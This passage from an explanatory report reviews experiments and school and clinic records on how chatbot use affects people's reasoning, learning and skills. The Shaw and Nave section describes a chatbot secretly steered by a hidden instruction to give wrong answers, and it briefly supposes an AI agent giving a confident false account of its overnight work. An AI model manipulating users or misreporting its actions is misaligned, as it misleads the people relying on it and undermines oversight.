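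Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and found nothing invented, which supports the first step of the method but not every later judgment the models made. Many of the guests are scientists and technologists, and the group may be readier than most people to argue about mechanisms. More importantly for the ranking, Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about the same harm and did not cover discrimination, democracy or the weakening of thought. Two people who agree about how likely each harm is can still disagree about which to deal with first.

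The companion debate may be the better model for the capacity-first view. One person may think that a student who reaches the right answer with a chatbot has lost nothing important, while another thinks that working it out was the point. A test of unaided performance would measure how much ability the student had lost, but not how much that loss matters. In the worked example, evidence could reduce the uncertainty about the chance of disaster, how long the loss lasts and what extra spending would achieve. Other questions are about value, including how bad a year of weakened thinking is, whether future deaths count for less and whether any total can outweigh an injustice.

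## Controlled experiments on thinking with AI

Experiments can answer some of the factual questions. If a researcher gives a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group, a large difference between the two halves is probably due to the chatbot. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't gives weaker evidence, because the heavy users may already have been busier or less interested in the task. Some experiments measure how well people think while the AI is available, and others measure how well they do after it is taken away. The results can differ, since a tool that raises people's scores while they use it may leave them less able to do the task without it.

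### Following a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

The most direct test of cognitive surrender is Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), from the Wharton School. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an intuitive wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because at 10 cents the two would cost $1.20.

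In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. A hidden instruction made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those who worked alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with access got 71.0 percent right when ChatGPT was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was not, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

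When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but some of these people would have made the same mistake without help. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Others who followed the chatbot may have checked its explanation and found it convincing. The 15-point fall is a better measure of the damage because it compares randomly assigned groups.

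Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were false. People who happened to receive more false answers were not significantly less confident. However, participants received no feedback on their performance, and anyone used to getting good answers from ChatGPT had reason to expect good answers here too. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

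The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third, with 450 people, paid about half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Everyone in these two experiments could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, placed at random, which shows how well they did alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

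| Experiment and condition | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit* | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30 seconds* | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

*The chatbot columns cover only people who consulted it at least twice.

Time pressure lowered scores by about 14 points when people worked alone. When the chatbot was accurate, its regular users did better in 30 seconds than people working alone did with no time limit, but when it was wrong, those users got only about one puzzle in eight right. People followed wrong advice most of the time even without a timer, and adding one did not reliably change how often they did.

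Pay and feedback helped more. People who had consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3 percent of its wrong answers, up from 20.0 percent, but still adopted most of them. They also followed more of its right answers. Because the pay and feedback came together, it is unclear which of them worked. If it was the feedback, the result may not carry over well to daily life, where nobody immediately tells a tenant that the chatbot has misread her lease.

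Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to adopt its mistakes, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### How accurate an AI has to be

Shaw and Nave do not calculate how accurate a chatbot must be before access to it helps people on average, but their figures are enough to work it out. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the AI is right. People gain 25 points on those questions and lose 15 on the rest, so they break even when

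25a = 15(1 − a), which gives a = 15/40 = 37.5 percent.

With the unrounded figures from the first experiment, the answer is 36 percent. That experiment's chatbot was designed to be wrong half the time, and access to it still raised average accuracy by about 5 points. If people used it in the same way, a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time would raise accuracy by 21 points.

The break-even point is low partly because participants did not adopt every answer the AI gave. Someone who adopted every answer would be as accurate as the AI, so she would gain only if it was more accurate than she was alone (45.8 percent on average). Participants rejected some of the wrong answers, and they probably asked for help with puzzles they would have failed anyway. The break-even point is higher for people who do well alone. It is about 53 percent for those who received pay and feedback in the third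 experiment, who got 64.2 percent right by themselves.

This calculation weakens the simplest version of the capacity-first argument, in which surrender is harmful because it gives people false beliefs. Current AI models rarely fail on puzzles this easy, so adults who surrender on them will usually be right more often than they would be on their own. As models improve, that will be true of more and harder questions.

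However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each wrong answer the AI causes does ten times as much harm as each right answer does good, the AI must be right about 86 percent of the time to break even. If the harm is a hundred times as great, the AI must be right about 98 percent of the time. A mistake like the false report about nuclear parts on a Chinese ship could outweigh years of accurate cargo reports.

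Better models also don't prevent manipulation. Shaw and Nave used a hidden instruction to steer their participants, and most people who asked the chatbot went along with it. A government or company that controls a popular chatbot could do the same on questions much harder to check than the price of a ball. This would be easier if the chatbot were right about everything else. Experiments on political persuasion test that danger more directly.

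Another problem is that people check less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. The AI in that study was almost always wrong by design, so nobody knows whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually good. It could be smaller, since people would more often have a right answer to give, but they would also get little practice at catching the AI's mistakes.

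This also matters to the misalignment-first view, whose supporters want people to notice when a capable system is doing something it shouldn't. Someone who accepts a confident wrong answer about a bat and a ball may also accept a confident false account of what an AI agent did overnight. The experiment therefore supports both views and gives no reason to rank one above the other.

### After the AI is gone

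Even an AI that is always right could leave people dependent on it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,222 people recruited online, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. (The lead author is Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University, not the essayist Evan Liu.) In the first of three experiments, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that already had each problem and its solution, and would give them the answer if they typed "answer?" The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

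The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading questions. The table shows results from the final three problems. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores, which lets researchers compare results across tasks. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, others | Effect size | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others | Effect size |
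|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues point out this flaw, and in the second trial they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The effect on solving fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The best estimate for fractions is a loss of about six percentage points,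 with weaker evidence that people gave up more.

How people used the chatbot seems to matter a great deal. In the second trial, 61 percent of the people given the chatbot said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. People who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI, and people who ignored the chatbot solved 89 percent. These three chatbot groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain part of the gap.

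It is also unclear what the participants lost, since adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while AI had solved them for many of the others. The result may reflect missed practice more than deskilling, which would make it closer to a failure to learn. A student who copies every homework exercise has the same problem on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people gave up because quick answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and because people who never struggle alone do not find out what they can do.

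The researchers present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but the trials fit the capacity-first view better, because even a population with excellent math skills could be gradually disempowered.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 trial that found a weaker effect on the same kind of task. People practised fractions with a chatbot that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on explicit request. Those with ordinary access later solved 62 percent of the test problems alone, compared with 65 percent for those who had practised without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues found. Fewer than 40 percent of the people with ordinary access ever asked for a full answer, and having to ask may have led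 some of them to try first.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, instead varied how many points people had to give up for help. They gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked alone in the first and last stages. In the 20-minute middle stage, one group had no help, and two groups could spend a small number of points to learn where one object belonged. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right and could only reveal positions, so it was more like an answer key than a chatbot.

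All three groups got faster between the first and last stages. People without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. Capacity-first writers would expect this pattern, but the evidence for a difference between no help and cheap help was weak and would not pass the usual statistical test. Accuracy in the last stage was about the same in all three groups, but the people with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had received none.

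Wu and colleagues also analyzed how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent more of the middle stage working alone improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers later. The researchers call this only an association, because people who like puzzles may both work longer and learn faster.

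They also found that scores achieved with AI help were a poor predictor of later performance. Predictions based on the middle stage overestimated how well people who had used the AI would do alone, and underestimated how well the others would do. An employer who sees only a new recruit's assisted work could likewise overestimate how well the recruit would do alone.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much better known than any of these trials. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and reported weaker brain connectivity in the ChatGPT group. Liu and colleagues count it among studies limited by small samples. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT had to write without it. The weaker connectivity is also hard to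 interpret as damage. Someone using a calculator presumably does less mental work than someone multiplying by hand, but that does not mean she has forgotten how to multiply. The study is a reason to run larger trials of unaided writing, but it adds little to the case that AI causes lasting harm.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

A chatbot can also be set up to give hints rather than answers. Bastani and colleagues tested both designs in a 2025 study of about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Hardman's *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates* reports that practice scores were 48 percent higher with plain GPT-4 and 127 percent higher with the hint version than without AI.

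Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had never had a chatbot. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder Not Easier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes this to students who asked for answers, copied them and moved on. The version with hints largely removed the damage. Its users had more than doubled their practice scores, but it did not clearly raise their exam scores, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out. According to Maier and colleagues, the students who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less.

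Other tutoring trials have found gains. In a physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more in the short run from a carefully designed AI tutor than from classes built around active exercises. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who received messages drafted by a tutoring model solved 66.2 percent of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those who chatted with human tutors alone. But a human tutor supervised the model and revised each message until it was good enough to send, so the trial does not show how pupils would do without the tutor.

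A much longer trial was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils chosen at random used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches instead of giving answers. Their mathematics improved slightly, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what other pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Many of those messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

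The capacity-first writers' preferred remedy faces a practical difficulty. The tutors that harm learning least make students work, and students who do not want to work can ignore them. A school may buy a chatbot that withholds answers, but its pupils can usually get them from another chatbot on their phones.

### Ordinary chatbots that helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial at Middlebury College in Vermont that does not fit the simple conclusion that AI tutors help and plain chatbots do harm. The trial gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use ordinary ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could not use AI. Everyone then took a test without help.

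Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. In a second session a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead on a test they had not expected, though this gap fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Their second essays, written without AI, were also better. However, students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and excluding those who admitted this cuts the first gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

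Much of the conflict with the trials by Liu and colleagues is probably due to the different tasks. The Middlebury students had to understand something new, and an explanation from ChatGPT is useful for that. The people doing fractions already knew the method and needed practice, which the chatbot took away. The incentives also differed. At Middlebury, each correct answer and each point for essay quality earned a ticket in a cash lottery, while the people doing fractions knew their answers would not affect their pay. The Middlebury students also could not use AI to finish early and leave. Outside an experiment they could, and they may spend the time saved on another subject or on leisure.

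Results here also varied with how students used AI. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61 percent of users mostly worked with the AI, for instance by asking it to explain a concept, while 9 percent had it do the work for them and 27 percent did both. Students who had it write the essay handed in better essays on the first day but had no such advantage a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hint-seekers and answer-seekers.

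Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found that AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI always weakens learning. It is weaker evidence about the effects of AI use at home, because many such experiments test specially designed tutors, and students there are more likely to open an ordinary chatbot. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) compared 334 university students who had only a textbook, could use an AI tutor after first reading by themselves, or could use the tutor from the start. Tutoring improved learning, and students did not read less.

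Experiments with workers have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another study, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. One explanation is that the senior lawyers already knew what a good draft looks like and could learn from the AI's version. If that is right, AI may be most likely to hold back people still learning their trade, and a test of only experienced staff would not show this effect.

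### A remedy that leaves the chatbot unrestricted

Maier and colleagues tested whether people would use a chatbot better if they were shown how they were using it. Their trial had 704 participants in five groups, four of which had AI. After each practice problem, two of the AI groups read a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what they might watch for next. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. The researchers also tried a scheme in which a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had done the work, 5 if the AI had supplied an intermediate result and 1 if it had given the whole answer. The points were not worth money.

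The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer. Without the points scheme, people requested the answer to 18 percent of problems without the messages and 13 percent with them. Their later unaided scores were 62 percent without the messages and 67 percent with them. The messages made a similar difference when the scheme was in place. The scheme itself had no clear effect on answer requests or later scores, and mainly discouraged people from using the assistant at all.

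The messages worked largely by breaking the habit of asking for one full answer after another. After asking for one, people asked for the next 70 percent of the time without messages and 56 percent of the time with them. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with the messages as without them.

The evidence for this remedy is promising but thin. Maier and colleagues had predicted that the messages would help, and they used a one-sided statistical test, which makes a predicted effect easier to confirm. On a stricter two-sided test, the improvement in unaided scores could be due to chance. People who saw the messages did about as well as those who had practised without AI, who scored 65 percent. The messages may have prevented a small loss, but nothing suggests that they made practising fractions with AI more effective than practising without it.

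If larger trials confirm the effect, the problem would look more tractable, because schools could start adding a few sentences after each exercise within a term, at almost no cost. That would strengthen the case for spending the next dollar on protecting people's thinking, even for someone who believes that misaligned AI is the greater danger. It would also suggest that the damage is easier to limit than some capacity-first writers fear, at least among people who want to learn. Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect measures aimed at users to act as "band-aids" and want companies to build AI that prioritizes people's long-term abilities over their immediate satisfaction.

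### Duration, recovery and citizenship

Nearly all of these trials ended within a week, some within an hour. Liu and colleagues tested people right after taking away the AI, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. It could build up, because each problem a person hands over makes the next one feel harder to do alone, or it could fade as people learn when a chatbot helps them. At Middlebury, the estimated benefit roughly halved in a week, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that it shrank at all. Records from Chinese schools and colonoscopy clinics cover longer periods.

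None of the trials tested recovery either. Researchers could easily do so by letting everyone practise alone for another half hour after removing the AI, then testing them again. If the people who had used AI caught up after a dozen fraction problems, they had only missed a warm-up. If they were still behind a month later, the effect would be more serious. The ranking in the worked example depended on how many years the loss of ability lasts, which a 15-minute experiment can't measure.

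It is even harder to draw conclusions about citizenship from experiments with puzzles. The reading trial by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing a skill that citizens use. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and had to work out how one author would answer the other. People who had just lost access to their chatbot did this worse, and voters need the same skill to follow a debate. But holding an official to account also takes some knowledge of the rules, the patience to fill in an appeal form and often the help of neighbours. AI could weaken some of these and strengthen others. For example, a man who would once have thrown away a confusing letter about his housing benefit might now ask a chatbot what it means and learn that he has 30 days to appeal.

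A better experiment would have some people use AI for everyday reading and writing for several months while others did without it. Researchers would then give both groups official decisions containing a hidden error and measure how many people found the error, how many appealed and how good their arguments were. They would need to run this test both with and without AI available, because most citizens will have a chatbot when they receive a real decision.

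## Records of long AI use in schools and clinics

Some schools and clinics have records of AI use that cover much longer periods than the trials. But AI was not assigned at random there, so researchers have to estimate how the users would have done without it.

### Homework and exams in one Chinese county

The most detailed record comes from a county of more than a million people in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of school data on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the county's secondary students. The data run from September 2022 to June 2025.

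In late June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students in a survey when they had first used generative AI, and more than 96 percent gave valid answers. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their apps, but nobody checked whether they did. By their own account, almost none used AI in 2022 and about 80 percent did by June 2025. The other data came from school computer systems, which recorded homework marks, the time between opening an assignment and handing it in, and marks in monthly closed-book exams.

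Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework marks were 18 percent higher and their exam marks 20 percent lower, relative to the average mark of students who had not started using it. An assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64.

The researchers estimated the effect by comparing changes in marks between students who started using AI and students who never used it. Suppose a girl averages 100 in the month before she starts using AI and 82 six months later, while students who never use it go from 100 to 101. Her marks have fallen by 18 and theirs have risen by 1, so the estimated effect is −19. The method assumes that her marks would have changed as theirs did if she had not started using AI.

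Before they started using AI, future users had almost the same marks as students who never used it, and the two groups' marks moved in parallel. Self-selection could still matter if something else changed in a student's life in the month she started. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China. The child might turn to a chatbot because nobody at home can help, and do worse because the parents have gone. A first smartphone could have a similar effect, since it brings games as well as chatbots.

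Strömberg and colleagues answer that such events almost never lower marks this much. Among students who were not using AI, only five had averages that fell by more than 20 percent over six months. Demombynes accepts this and thinks other shocks probably played a very minor part. The economists also looked at county-wide exams, in which every school sets the same questions, and found a fall of 23 percent. This makes it unlikely that teachers caused the result by changing their own exams.

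In another, less reassuring check, they repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group, which added students who had not yet started using AI to those who never did. The estimates for exams, homework marks and homework time, and their margins of error, matched the original results to two decimal places. Adding that many students should change the numbers at least slightly, so the software may have used the same comparison group twice.

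The loss varied a good deal between subjects and students:

| Subject or group | Change in monthly exam marks |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | −27% |
| Science and mathematics | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | −24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | −17% |
| Top third before AI | −24% |
| Bottom third before AI | −16% |
| Up to 1 hour of AI a week | −5% |
| 5 hours or more a week | −30% |

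Politics was among the worst-affected subjects, but this gives little support to the democratic half of the capacity-first view, because a politics exam in a Chinese school tests knowledge of an official curriculum. A student could do badly in it and still be good at spotting an official's weak argument. Losses rose with hours of use, as one would expect if AI caused them, although students who spend five hours a week with a chatbot may differ from light users in other ways.

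### Length of use and year of adoption

The loss in monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. The loss in entrance exams took two years to reach its full size, which was 24 percent for high school and 18 percent for college. Zhang Yongyi (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, points out that people shared these two figures online as if they applied to every AI user, when the average loss in the entrance exams was only about 7 percent.

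The larger figures also depend on an unusual group. A student who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023. Few students in the county used AI then, and Doubao, later one of their favorite chatbots, had not yet come out.

The economists also compared students at different dates who had all used AI for five months. The loss was about 25 percent in early 2023 and 16 percent in June 2025. The economists suggest that students or teachers were adapting. If so, the loss may not last, which would lower its rank in the worked example.

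But the early figure comes from students who said they started using AI in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Some may have looked up the date of an older account with a company that later added a chatbot. In that case, their marks should not have fallen by a quarter by the following spring. Either many of the reported dates are wrong or something other than AI lowered these students' marks, and both possibilities make the apparent recovery doubtful.

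Even if the loss per user shrank, the number of users grew faster. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that AI lowered the average mark of all students in the county by 3.4 percent over the first two school years and by 9.9 percent by June 2025. Both figures are the estimated loss per user multiplied by the share of students using AI, not an observed fall in the county's results.

### How large the loss is

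The fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of marks among students. Demombynes calls this "extraordinarily large" for education research. As a comparison, he cites a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31. The size of the Chinese result depends heavily on which spread one divides by:

| Mark and spread used | Calculation | Standard deviations |
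|---|---|---|
| Average of all subjects, whole period | 20 ÷ 14.7 | 1.4 |
| Average of all subjects, September 2022 only | 20 ÷ 11 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics only, whole period | 22 ÷ 26.2 | 0.84 |

Students' average marks vary less than their marks in one subject, because good and bad subjects partly cancel out. Most education studies test a single subject, so 0.84 is the fairest figure to compare with their results. It is still a very large fall, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 20th percentile.

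The subjects cancel out more than one would expect, though. Strömberg and colleagues say that averaging cuts the spread roughly in half. For eight subjects with equal spread, the rule is

spread of the average ÷ spread of one subject = √((1 + 7c)/8)

where c is the correlation between marks in any two subjects, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. If the ratio is one half, c is only 1/7, or 0.14. Students who are good at physics are usually good at mathematics too, and a correlation of 0.5 would be unremarkable. With that correlation, the same fall of 20 points would be about 0.9 standard deviations instead of 1.4. There may be an innocent explanation. Teachers wrote the monthly exams, and if some were much harder than others, marks in single subjects would look more scattered than the students' abilities really were.

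The students also saved surprisingly little time for such a large loss. They spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, out of 42 to 44 hours of classes and homework. The economists suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most studying because it makes students retrieve what they know. They also suggest that students who hand their homework to AI probably hand over other tasks too. That is plausible, but their data do not cover those other tasks.

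These problems cast more doubt on the size of the loss than on its direction. The randomized Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues also found a loss. The NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, reports that a journal retracted a review of 51 studies that had claimed ChatGPT improved learning. Better evidence of gains remains, including the trial by Contractor and Reyes.

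### The time that students saved

Strömberg and colleagues, a group of economists, infer from homework times that most students who used AI let it do the work. Students without AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes per assignment, so they count any user who finished faster as outsourcing homework. By this measure, 58 percent of users outsourced it, and 81 percent of those who had used AI for more than five months did. Half of this longer-term group took less than 45 minutes, which they call full outsourcing. The education writer Benjamin Riley first applied this 50 percent figure to all students in his essay *the 50 percent problem* (2026). His later version, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026), correctly applies it to users only.

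AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as students who spent the same time without AI. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued from this that AI users do as well or better once one controls for study time. Riley replied that such a control erases the study's main finding. He is right about the overall effect, because AI probably did much of the damage by shortening the time students spent on homework, and controlling for study time removes that part of the effect.

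Richards's point is more useful for finding a remedy, since it suggests that AI need not harm students who keep working. But Strömberg told Riley that only four of the students who had used AI for more than five months ever spent more than 65 minutes on homework. It is also unclear whether longer hours would help the rest, because the students who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot, and a rule about homework time would not teach anyone how to do that.

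The losses look more like failure to learn than deskilling. Marks fell within months on monthly exams, which mostly test recent lessons. They fell more slowly on entrance exams, which also cover earlier years, as students used AI through more of the material. If AI had made students forget what they already knew, their entrance exam marks should have dropped sooner. The economists did not track students who stopped using AI, so it is unknown how quickly students could catch up.

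### Experienced doctors working without AI

An August 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology bears more directly on deskilling. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI.

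Zhang reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of unaided examinations after several months of using it. Each doctor had done roughly 2,000 or more colonoscopies, so failure to learn the skill cannot explain the fall.

Other explanations are possible. The later patients were different people, and if they were healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Busier schedules could also have led doctors to find fewer by leaving less time for each examination. A comparison with clinics that never adopted AI could test some of these explanations, but the study compared the same centers at two times. The Chinese study has a stronger design in this respect because it compares students who used AI with students at the same schools who did not.

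The doctors may also have kept their skill but stopped using it fully. A doctor who is used to AI flagging growths may search less carefully when it is off, and a few days of practice might correct that. Deskilling would take longer to undo. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing doctors again after several weeks without AI.

If the result is right, experience protects less than the study of patent lawyers suggested. The difference may come from the tasks, because a lawyer can learn from reading a finished draft, while a doctor who sees a mark on a screen learns where to look but not how to search.

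The loss matters more if doctors often have to work without AI. A clinic that always has it may still find more adenomas overall. The lost skill would matter when the system fails, when a patient goes to a clinic without it, or when a doctor has to catch something the AI missed.

### What students say about their own habits

Surveys are much cheaper than exam records, and people often cite them as evidence that thinking is declining. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. It asked how much they trusted generative AI, how routinely they used it, and about three habits in their coursework: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically.

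Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported practising these habits significantly less. More surprisingly, the link was stronger for students who liked technology, took risks easily and felt confident with computers. Previous experience with AI or with university study did not protect students.

Choudhuri and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which trust leads to use and use weakens the habits. They took the direction of these effects from their theory, but students who were never curious about a course may use AI more for that reason. The study therefore cannot establish that anyone's habits got worse, although they write of a possible "cognitive debt cycle".

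The survey also measured what students said about their habits, not how well they could think. A student who accepts every wrong answer a chatbot gives her may report better habits than a more self-critical classmate who checks everything. Reviews cite similar surveys of workers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), for example, describes one of 319 people who use AI in their jobs, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

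Such surveys can identify groups that deserve closer study. If confident computer users are especially likely to stop checking AI output, AI lessons that mainly build confidence could do harm. Researchers could test this by surveying first-year students, giving them problems to solve without AI, and repeating both each year.

### Test results for whole populations

If AI were weakening people's thinking on a large scale, national test results should eventually show it, but they rarely reveal the cause. In early 2024, US high school seniors had their lowest average reading score since 1992 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Scores were already falling before ChatGPT appeared, and these students had also lived through the pandemic and grown up with smartphones. Chatbots became available to all of them at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group.

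Records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program with more than four million users a year, allow a better comparison. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), by Cosyn and Kurd-Misto with Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, compares problems that are easy to give to a chatbot with problems that are not. Students can paste a word problem into ChatGPT, but for a graphing problem they have to upload a picture and then draw the graph in ALEKS themselves.

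The ten-year record covers 3.2 million learning interactions. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8 percent a quarter, or 26.9 percent over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3 percent among high school students and 9.0 percent among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. Time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*.

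In college placement testing, students who practised in ALEKS without supervision got more word problems right than students had before ChatGPT. On the supervised test that followed, they got about 60 percent of word problems right, compared with about 80 percent in earlier years. Results on graphing problems did not decline from earlier years.

This is good evidence against the pandemic or a general loss of interest in mathematics as the cause, since either should have hurt graphing too. FutureEd finds it hard to think of any explanation other than AI. Weaker reading could explain part of the fall in supervised scores, because students have to read a word problem before they can solve it, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Weak readers should take longer over word problems, not finish them sooner, and they should not do better when unsupervised.

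The researchers could not see whether students had a chatbot open, and two of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The sample includes only users of one program, and the learning figures come from students who practised and retook the placement test. The records isolate AI's part in mathematics homework better than a national average can, but they provide little evidence about adults or about reading a court decision.

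Earlier technologies give some reason to expect less harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, and a study in which using digital technology was associated with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second finding has the same weakness as the student survey, since people already in cognitive decline may stop using their devices. The calculator studies are stronger evidence, but a student with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply. A chatbot makes that decision for her, which is most of the effort in a word problem.

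### A mathematical model of long-term change

No record yet shows what decades of AI use do to people. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, explore the question in theory. Their model has three variables. X is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, Y is accumulated knowledge and skill, and Z is the capability of AI. X and Y use a scale like that of an IQ test, with an average of 100. Without AI, they change each year at these rates:

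change in X = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

change in Y = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

In each equation, the first number is a constant input and the second term makes the ability fade. The last term makes the two abilities support each other, since people use reasoning to gain knowledge and knowledge to reason. With these numbers, reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105, which is meant to resemble normal aging.

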